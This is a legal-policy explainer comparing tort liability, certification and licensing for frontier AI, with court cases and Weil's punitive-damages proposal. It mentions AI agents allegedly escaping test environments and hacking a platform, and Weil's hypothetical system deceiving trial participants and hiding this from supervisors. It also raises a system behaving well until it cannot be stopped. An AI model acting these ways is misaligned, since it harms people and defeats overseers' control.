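# Liability, Private Governance and Licensing for Frontier AI Risk

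## What are the three tools, and how do they differ?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws usually define them by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or what the model can do in tests. The same model can find security flaws for a bank or for a thief, and American lawmakers, scholars and companies disagree about how the law should make developers guard against such misuse.

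Tort liability lets people harmed by a model sue its developer for compensation. Under certification, a private standards body checks the developer's safety practices, and a developer that passes gets some protection from such suits. Licensing requires the developer to get the government's permission before building or releasing the model.

### Why a developer may take too little care

The economic case for any of these tools starts with a negative externality, a cost that one party creates and others bear. The legal scholar Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on third parties. A developer that counts only its own costs will spend less on safety than is best for society as a whole, even if it has no ill will.

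Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, uses the example of a restaurant in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2012). Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. The sprinklers therefore reduce expected harm (the probability times the size) from $4,000 to $1,000. They are worth buying because this $3,000 reduction exceeds their price. But if the diners bear all the harm and cannot recover compensation, the owner saves $2,000 by not installing them.

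The law can give the owner a reason to install sprinklers by acting either before a fire or after one. A fire inspector can visit beforehand and impose a fine of more than $2,000 if the sprinklers are missing. Or a court can make a careless owner pay for the damage after a fire. An owner without sprinklers then faces expected damages of $4,000, so it makes sense to spend the $2,000 to install them. Lawyers call the inspector's approach *ex ante* and the court's *ex post*. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that the discussion of responsible AI has focused too much on the *ex ante* approach, because some harms emerge only once people use a system, and nobody can reliably predict them. The obvious objection to relying on the *ex post* approach is that damages cannot undo a death.

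### How each tool works

| | Tort liability | Certification with a liability shield | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge and jury | A private body under government oversight | A government agency |
| When | After harm | Before harm, with repeat audits | Before development or release |
| On what information | Evidence from both sides about one actual harm | Audits against the body's own standards | The developer's submissions and tests of what the model might do |
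| Sanction | Damages | Loss of the certificate, and with it the shield | Refusal or withdrawal of permission |

**Tort liability** is the duty to pay damages for wrongfully harming someone. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) defines its two basic forms. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

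Both rules can lead the restaurant owner to install sprinklers, but they differ in who bears the harm that remains. Even with sprinklers there is a 1% chance of fire, which amounts to $1,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful owner owes nothing for that harm, so the victims bear it. Under strict liability the owner bears it, and so has a reason to consider whether the restaurant is worth running at that scale. Shavell points out that the same difference arises for any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. Negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because they have to determine both how much care was reasonable and how much the defendant took.

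**Certification with a liability shield** is a newer idea. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest version for frontier AI. A legislature would create a government commission, which would authorize private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Participation would be voluntary. A developer that joined and passed would gain a safe harbor, or conditional legal protection, against tort claims over what other people do with its models. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people.

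Liability shields range in strength from full immunity from a class of claims to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the developer was careful until the injured party brings evidence otherwise. California's SB 813, a bill on private AI safety bodies, became law in changed form in September 2026. An early version would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

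**Licensing** reverses the starting point. A developer may ordinarily release what it likes and answer for the results. Under a licensing regime, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it, companies must seek permission from regulators before certain activities, such as developing or deploying systems especially likely to threaten national security. This is stricter than most safety regulation, which sets rules and punishes those who break them but lets a company go ahead without asking. Of the three tools, only licensing lets an official stop a release that the developer wants to make. (Ball's commission also hands out licenses, which can confuse matters, but it licenses the private auditors and has no say over individual models.)

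### Shavell's four tests

The standard starting point for deciding which tool suits which danger is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984), which compares lawsuits brought after harm with safety rules imposed before it. Which works better depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

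A companion paper puts most of this into a short formula. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that makes

*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. But a firm that faces only lawsuits minimizes something else:

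*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue after harm and *y* is the firm's total assets. The firm pays only if somebody sues, and then it pays the harm or its total assets, whichever is smaller. If suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are identical and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the firm takes too little care. Regulation in this model means a standard that a firm must meet before it may engage in the activity, which is close to licensing. Its weakness is that the regulator cannot tell one firm's risks from another's.

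**Who knows more.** Because the regulator can't tell how risky each firm is, it sets one standard for all of them. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little, whereas liability lets each firm act on what it knows about itself. Frontier developers surely know more about their own models than any agency does, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect a significant gap in information and technical skill. An agency also has to keep up with a technology that changes faster than its rules (the pacing problem). So far, the comparison favors liability.

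It favors liability less for frontier AI than for most industries, though. Ball stresses that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and a firm that underestimates a danger will also underestimate the damages it might owe. As a result, Van der Merwe and colleagues argue, the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that judge their own models safest, whether or not they are right. Shavell extends the 1983 model to a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that the firms do not, and in that case a rule can correct their mistake. An agency with classified intelligence about foreign hackers might have such knowledge.

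**Whether the injurer can pay.** Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) notes that even large firms can be judgment-proof. The leading AI developers can pay for everyday harms but may be unable to pay for the worst ones, so for the worst harms this test favors rules set in advance.

**Whether the injurer may escape suit.** If the restaurant's victims sue after only one fire in four, expected damages without sprinklers fall from $4,000 to $1,000, and the owner no longer buys sprinklers. Shavell shows that damages should rise as the chance of liability falls, so a court could in principle restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm in each case, but it would need to know that chance.

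AI gives injurers several ways to escape liability. People often cannot prove, or even recognize, that an AI system harmed them, according to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report by a US Commerce Department agency. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief steals someone's bank password with a model's help, and the victim may never learn that AI played a part. The problem is probably worst for small harms spread over many people, since a large and conspicuous disaster would attract investigators. But even after a disaster, the victims would have to connect the damage to something the developer did or failed to do.

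A negligence rule costs less to run than inspecting everyone. Suppose it costs $500 to check whether a restaurant has sprinklers. An inspector who visits every restaurant spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, so if a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1% chance of fire, the expected cost is $5. Shavell finds that random inspections reduce this advantage but don't eliminate it.

Each lawsuit that does happen is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ball similarly reports that roughly half of tort compensation reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. This test may matter least for frontier AI, because there are few firms to inspect and even thorough oversight would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

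The tests do not all support the same tool. Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, and that society should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI has features of both groups, which helps explain why informed people draw different conclusions from the same considerations. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil, in a reply to them, would choose tort law, arguing that liability directly addresses the externality that causes the problem. The two can also be combined, which is usually the better choice in the 1983 model.

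Shavell's comparison does not treat certification separately. Supporters of certification rely mostly on the knowledge test. Ball, for example, expects competing private bodies to adopt new technology, including AI, faster than a government agency would. Certification does worse by design on the test of escaping suit, because the shield lowers *q* for certified developers. Their reason to take care then depends more on how good the private standard is and how strictly the body enforces it. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that shielded developers would have less reason to do more than the standard requires.

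### A hypothetical case

A criminal uses a released frontier model to disable a regional hospital network. Patients die, and the losses come to $2 billion.

In a negligence suit, the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent this kind of misuse, and whether its failure to do so caused the deaths and losses. Under strict liability, the court would ask only about causation.

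With certification, a private body would have checked before the attack whether the developer met its safety standards. Afterward, a court would ask whether the certificate was valid when the attack happened and whether the developer had done anything to forfeit the liability shield.

A licensing agency would have reviewed the model before anyone outside the company could use it, to decide whether the risk of an attack like this one was low enough to allow the release.

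## What does tort law already require of AI developers?

The patients and families in the hospital case would not need a new law to sue the developer. Tort law covers almost every risky activity unless a legislature has exempted it. Judges make most of it, case by case, and each of the 50 states has its own version. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. It is much less clear what courts would count as reasonable care in building a frontier model, or when they would hold the developer liable for someone else's crime.

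### A negligence claim, step by step

A person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is often the easiest of these to prove. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. A contract can limit this duty, but the developer's terms of service don't bind the patients, who never agreed to them. The developer's best answer is that the law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from criminals. The patients would reply that the developer helped create the danger by releasing the model.

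Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. Courts and scholars often explain it with the Hand formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

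Most precautions reduce the probability of an accident without eliminating it, so in practice *P* is the size of that reduction.

Suppose that the hospital attack, with its $2 billion of losses, had a 1% chance of happening if the developer did nothing. The developer could have taken two precautions, one after the other (all the figures except the $2 billion are invented):

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of attack | Expected harm avoided | Does the developer owe it? |
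|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for hacking misuse and monitor accounts | $8 million | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $10 million | Yes |
| Then delay release to build stronger safeguards | $30 million | Falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $8 million | No |

The developer was negligent if it skipped the tests and monitoring, but not if it did both and released on schedule. This result depends on a more precise estimate of risk than anyone can make for a new model. If testing and monitoring would have cut the chance of an attack only to 0.7%, they would have avoided $6 million of expected harm, and skipping them would not have been negligent.

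The other quantities are uncertain too. A safeguard against this attack would probably stop other attacks as well, and the calculation should include all the harm it prevents. But a filter that blocks help for hackers may also block help for the people who defend hospitals from them, and that loss counts against the filter. Juries rarely do this calculation. The judge usually tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they answer knowing that the attack happened.

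Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual question is whether the harm would have happened even if the developer had been careful. The patients would need evidence that the criminal used this model and that the missing safeguard would have prevented the attack. The developer could argue that the criminal would have switched to another company's model. The legal question is whether the harm was too remote or unforeseeable for the developer to be responsible. The developer would probably contest this part hardest, because a criminal carried out the attack.

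Damage is easy to show for the patients who died, but harder to show for some of the other losses in the $2 billion total. Negligence law mainly protects bodies and property, and many states refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the income a nearby pharmacy loses while the hospital is closed. Lawyers could also dispute whether a disabled computer counts as damaged property. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some harms to society, such as election interference, hardly fit the damage requirement.

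### Industry custom as evidence of care

Because the risks are hard to quantify, a jury will look for simpler evidence, such as what other developers do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a safety statute is often stronger evidence, and some courts treat it as conclusive. If the hospital attacker's model came from a company that did not test for hacking misuse before release, and every rival did, that company would struggle to defend itself. Voluntary standards can therefore have legal force even when no regulator enforces them.

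A developer that follows the custom can still be held liable, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, also decided by Hand, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A jury could likewise decide that all the frontier developers were careless. This matters more in AI than in most industries because so few companies build frontier models that three or four competitors may set the custom to suit themselves.

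A company normally has to comply with government safety rules, but courts don't treat compliance as proof that it took reasonable care. A legislature can change this, as the early version of SB 813 would have done for certified developers.

### Product liability and strict liability

The patients might also bring claims that depend less on whether the developer was careless.

Product liability lets people sue the maker of a defective product. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies from state to state, though lawyers often call it strict. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is usually liable however careful it was. If the design itself is dangerous, courts in many states ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, a test close to the Hand formula. A manufacturer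 can also be liable for failing to warn people of a danger. Copies of a model don't differ the way bottles do, so claims against AI developers are mostly about design and warnings.

In the hospital case, the patients would argue that a model without effective safeguards against hacking has a defective design. They would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on this in 2024, and the most common answer seemed to be that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one, such as a car.

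Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would help the patients most, since they would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Very few companies build frontier models, and the risks may be unusually large, so a court could conceivably put this work in the same category as storing explosives in a city. But judges rarely add to the category, and they tend not to apply strict liability to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control. The second limit might matter less for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for one that anybody can download.

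Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability for AI developers, partly because courts would find it easier to apply than negligence. Weil also argues that negligence only pushes developers to adopt well-established safety measures, whereas developers that expect to pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to invent better ones. Weil would add punitive damages to deal with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it should do so only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidize AI work whose benefits go mainly to other people. That reply assumes that courts can trace harms to the right developer, which is especially difficult when a criminal is involved.

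### When someone else misuses the model

Courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause", which relieves the defendant of liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. Frontier developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse in general, because they have warned about it so often. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg acknowledging concerns about the misuse of advanced AI in cyberattacks. The hospital's lawyers would surely show a jury statements like that one.

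Foreseeability is flexible, however. Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. Other states have been more willing to let victims of mass shootings sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ similarly over AI, so the hospital's patients might win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

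Three suits in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University now raise this issue. One plaintiff, a widow, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI responded to one of the suits that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it asked the court to dismiss all three. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

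Liability may depend on how specific the foreseeable danger has to be. OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan violence, but that is different from knowing about this gunman. A developer has a weaker defense once it has been warned about a particular person. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but it shows that a court can sometimes act before the worst harm happens.

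Developers also argue that others should share the blame. Anthropic told NTIA that making model developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress, and the software company Salesforce said that its customers decide how to use its general-purpose tools. In the hospital case, the criminal is the most to blame but probably can't pay $2 billion, even if the police find the right person, so the patients would sue the developer.

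The causal chain is shorter when no criminal is involved. A complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked into another company's online platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues considered a similar hypothetical, in which a computer worm escapes during a company's own tests, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

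### The chatbot death cases

Most of the lawsuits that have tested these rules so far concern harm to users themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

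Tech Justice Law, a group that brings such cases, reads that ruling to mean that the language model is a product and that its outputs are not protected speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned the app's design features. The narrower reading is closer to the opinion itself, in which Judge Conway distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in it and declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

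The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his death at least partly on his misuse of the chatbot. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. Causation is a serious obstacle for the family because courts have traditionally treated suicide as breaking the causal chain, although they recognize exceptions.

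In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared legal issues and evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One plaintiff, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his 15-year-old son talked about suicide. The families mostly claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside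 product liability law. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the families will still have their negligence claims.

Another of the coordinated cases is closer to the hospital example, because the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The two estates have sued separately, one in federal court and the other in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge let the federal suit go ahead alongside the state one, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

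State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC. Eight more states announced suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states filed separately, however, so eight courts may rule on much the same allegations.

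These cases could settle whether a chatbot is a product, which would matter a great deal to the hospital's patients. They will probably do less to clarify causation in a cyberattack, because a company whose chatbot talks to a distressed teenager for months has a much more direct connection with the victim than one whose model a criminal uses against a hospital.

### The suit to halt frontier development

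On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If they won, a court would be using a power that people normally associate with a licensing agency.

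The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against business practices that break other laws. They do not sue for negligence or ask for damages. They object to five practices, including the development of artificial general intelligence and the use of AI systems to improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. These allegations resemble California's legal definition of a nuisance.

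A private plaintiff can use this law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer it sued, the California Supreme Court accepted that diverting resources in this way can meet the requirement.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. No court had ruled on the suit by November 13, and no defendant had responded. The suit seems unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to halt work at several of the world's largest companies, mostly to prevent harm that has not yet happened, without a statute that clearly forbids that work.

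### Proposed changes in Congress and Europe

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises. Injured people, the US attorney general and the states could all sue. The bill would also bar developers from making customers waive their rights by contract, and it would let states pass stronger protections. According to Swenson, Congress had still not regulated AI by the time of the November 2026 suit.

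The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product. It would help the hospital's patients less, because they would still have to show that the design was defective and that the defect caused their injuries, despite the criminal's part in the attack.

The European Union has gone further on product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

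Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. That would help the patients if the hospital were in Europe, but they would still need to show that the model was defective. The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

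The EU abandoned its other proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring negligence-type claims over AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. NTIA thought in 2024 that such a regime might also affect how companies handled risk outside Europe. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence-type claims therefore still depend on each country's own law, much as they depend on state law in America.

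### Should judges and juries make AI policy?

Dean Ball, who favors private certification, thinks America already relies too much on tort law. A developer can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and the answer may differ between states. Ball objects to leaving such technical decisions to whichever judges and juries happen to get the cases, because their verdicts become AI policy for everyone. He also expects lawyers to stretch any new liability for catastrophes until it covers ordinary business. He cites research that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies more careful. Where the parties can negotiate, he would rather they decide by contract who pays.

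The litigation so far supports Ball's point about unpredictability. More than a year after the *Garcia* ruling, OpenAI was still disputing in both California and Florida whether a chatbot is a product. Higher courts may eventually resolve the question, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that most viable claims settle before they produce new law.

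Defenders of tort law reply that it at least applies now, without a new agency or an act of Congress, and covers harms nobody predicted. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single regulator. Lawsuits are expensive, but the expense hurts victims as well as developers and is arguably a reason to make lawsuits cheaper.

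A bank that buys access to a model can rely on a contract, because it can negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. The hospital's patients had no chance to negotiate. If a careless developer did not have to compensate them, they would bear the losses themselves, even though they could have done nothing to make the model safer.

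## Can liability deter a catastrophe that no company could pay for?

The largest AI developers could pay for the $2 billion in harm from the hospital attack. But liability deters a developer much less when the harm could exceed everything it owns, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, so $10 trillion is equivalent to about a million deaths. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

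The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so it faces only $50 million of that expected loss. Other people bear the remaining $950 million.

If the company could halve the risk with a $200 million safeguard, society would avoid $500 million of expected harm, but the company would avoid only $25 million of expected losses, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A court could not fix this by raising the damages, because the company already loses everything in a catastrophe. The victims would probably not receive even $500 billion, since much of a company's value rests on investors' hopes for future profits.

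Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to collect damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil gives the examples of disasters that stop the courts from working or leave nobody alive to sue. Almost every American state also ignores the value of a life to the person who lost it when calculating damages, so quick and painless human extinction would, strictly speaking, produce none. Weil doubts that judges would apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislatures to change it.

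### Weil's remedy

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, by combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Weil was still promoting all three in February 2026, according to an event notice from Harvard College (2026).

Strict liability would give a developer, like the restaurant owner, a reason to consider whether the activity is worth its risk. Weil expects that courts applying a negligence standard would not ask whether a developer should have built that kind of model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make the model safe, that may be the most important question.

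Law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that courts should impose it, because developers themselves describe risks that no safeguard fully removes. But Porcaro concedes that this kind of strict liability has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. A state legislature could settle the matter by statute.

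A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required insurance accordingly, so models with more dangerous capabilities would need more cover. The developer could release the model only if it could afford a policy that an insurer was willing to sell, or if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk themselves. Weil wants insurers involved because a developer that underestimated the danger would still have to convince a more cautious company. The requirement could therefore stop a release even if no official refused permission.

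Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would also use them to charge for harm that could have happened but didn't.

In Weil's main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A system willing to do this might have done something far worse, and the jury decides that deploying it created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, since their purpose is to deter companies, not to compensate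 victims.

The $500 billion company would need a much larger penalty, because a near miss may never happen. If the company's model has a 1% chance of causing one, a court would have to award $950 million divided by 1%, or $95 billion, to make the company expect to pay the missing $950 million. The drug trial example leaves out this step, so charging the $2 billion once gives the company the right incentive only if a near miss was certain.

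### The precautions have to overlap

Charging for near misses makes a catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions reduce the risk of both. The drug company could respond to the lawsuit by finding out why its system deceives people, which might also prevent a disaster. Or it could have a nurse call every participant, which would protect the participants but do almost nothing to reduce the larger danger.

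Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, builds this condition into a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, which is $950 million in the running example. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is the total compensable harm that the company should have expected from the model. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

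Suppose half of a model's expected compensable harm comes from leaking customer records, with an *EP* of 0.2, and half from deceiving its supervisors, with an *EP* of 1. For an equally serious injury, a victim of the deception would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of the leak. The company would then have more reason to work on preventing the deception.

The formula also accounts for the chance of a near miss, as long as *CT* is the harm expected in advance. An unlikely near miss makes *CT* small and the award large. But Weil suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system actually did. A court that did so would lose this adjustment and set the damages far too low.

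The formula compares *EP* with an average, so it divides up the whole of *N* even when every small harm is only weakly connected to catastrophe. A court would therefore first have to decide whether the connection was strong enough to justify any punitive damages.

### What if there are no warning shots?

This works only if near misses are much more likely than catastrophes. The table holds the missing $950 million constant and varies the chance of a near miss. It leaves out ordinary compensation, which would be small by comparison.

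| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | What a $500 billion company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.5 billion | $950 million |
| 1% | $95 billion | $950 million |
| 0.19% | $500 billion | $950 million |
| 0.1% | $950 billion | $500 million |
| 0.01% | $9.5 trillion | $50 million |

If the chance of a near miss is below 0.19% (19 times the chance of the catastrophe), the company can't pay the award and the judgment-proof problem returns.

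Weil accepts that liability works badly for dangers that give no warning, but in the AXRP interview describes several ways a dangerous system might reveal itself early. It might care only about a short-term goal and not mind getting caught afterward, or it might try to gain power and fail. Weil also points out that expecting near misses can deter companies even if none happen. Weil's reply is weakest for a system capable enough to behave well until nobody can stop it.

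A company might also prevent the small incidents and ignore the large risk. Weil's formula removes most of the reward for doing this. If the company cuts the chance of a near miss from 1% to 0.5% without making a catastrophe less likely, the award doubles to $190 billion and the company still expects to pay $950 million. Weil acknowledges that a company could avoid these awards by eliminating small incidents. The table shows that even cutting the chance to 0.1% would save it $450 million.

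### Can juries estimate the risk?

No jury can look up the chance that an AI system would have caused a catastrophe. In the running example, a jury that thought the chance was 1 in 100,000 would award $9.5 billion. A jury that thought it was 1 in 1,000 would award $950 billion, which is more than the company is worth.

Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, even if the officials behind it never write one down. A regulator must also know which precautions would help, and must decide before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed. It would hear experts from both sides, who could use tests of whether the model could cause a particular disaster and how likely it was to try. Weil would have the jury decide what risk a reasonable person should have estimated when the model was released, so that hindsight doesn't inflate the estimate.

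Weil also argues that juries can make large errors without doing much damage, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. That is only partly right. A company can't pay more than it has, so awards that are much too high don't fully make up for awards that are much too low.

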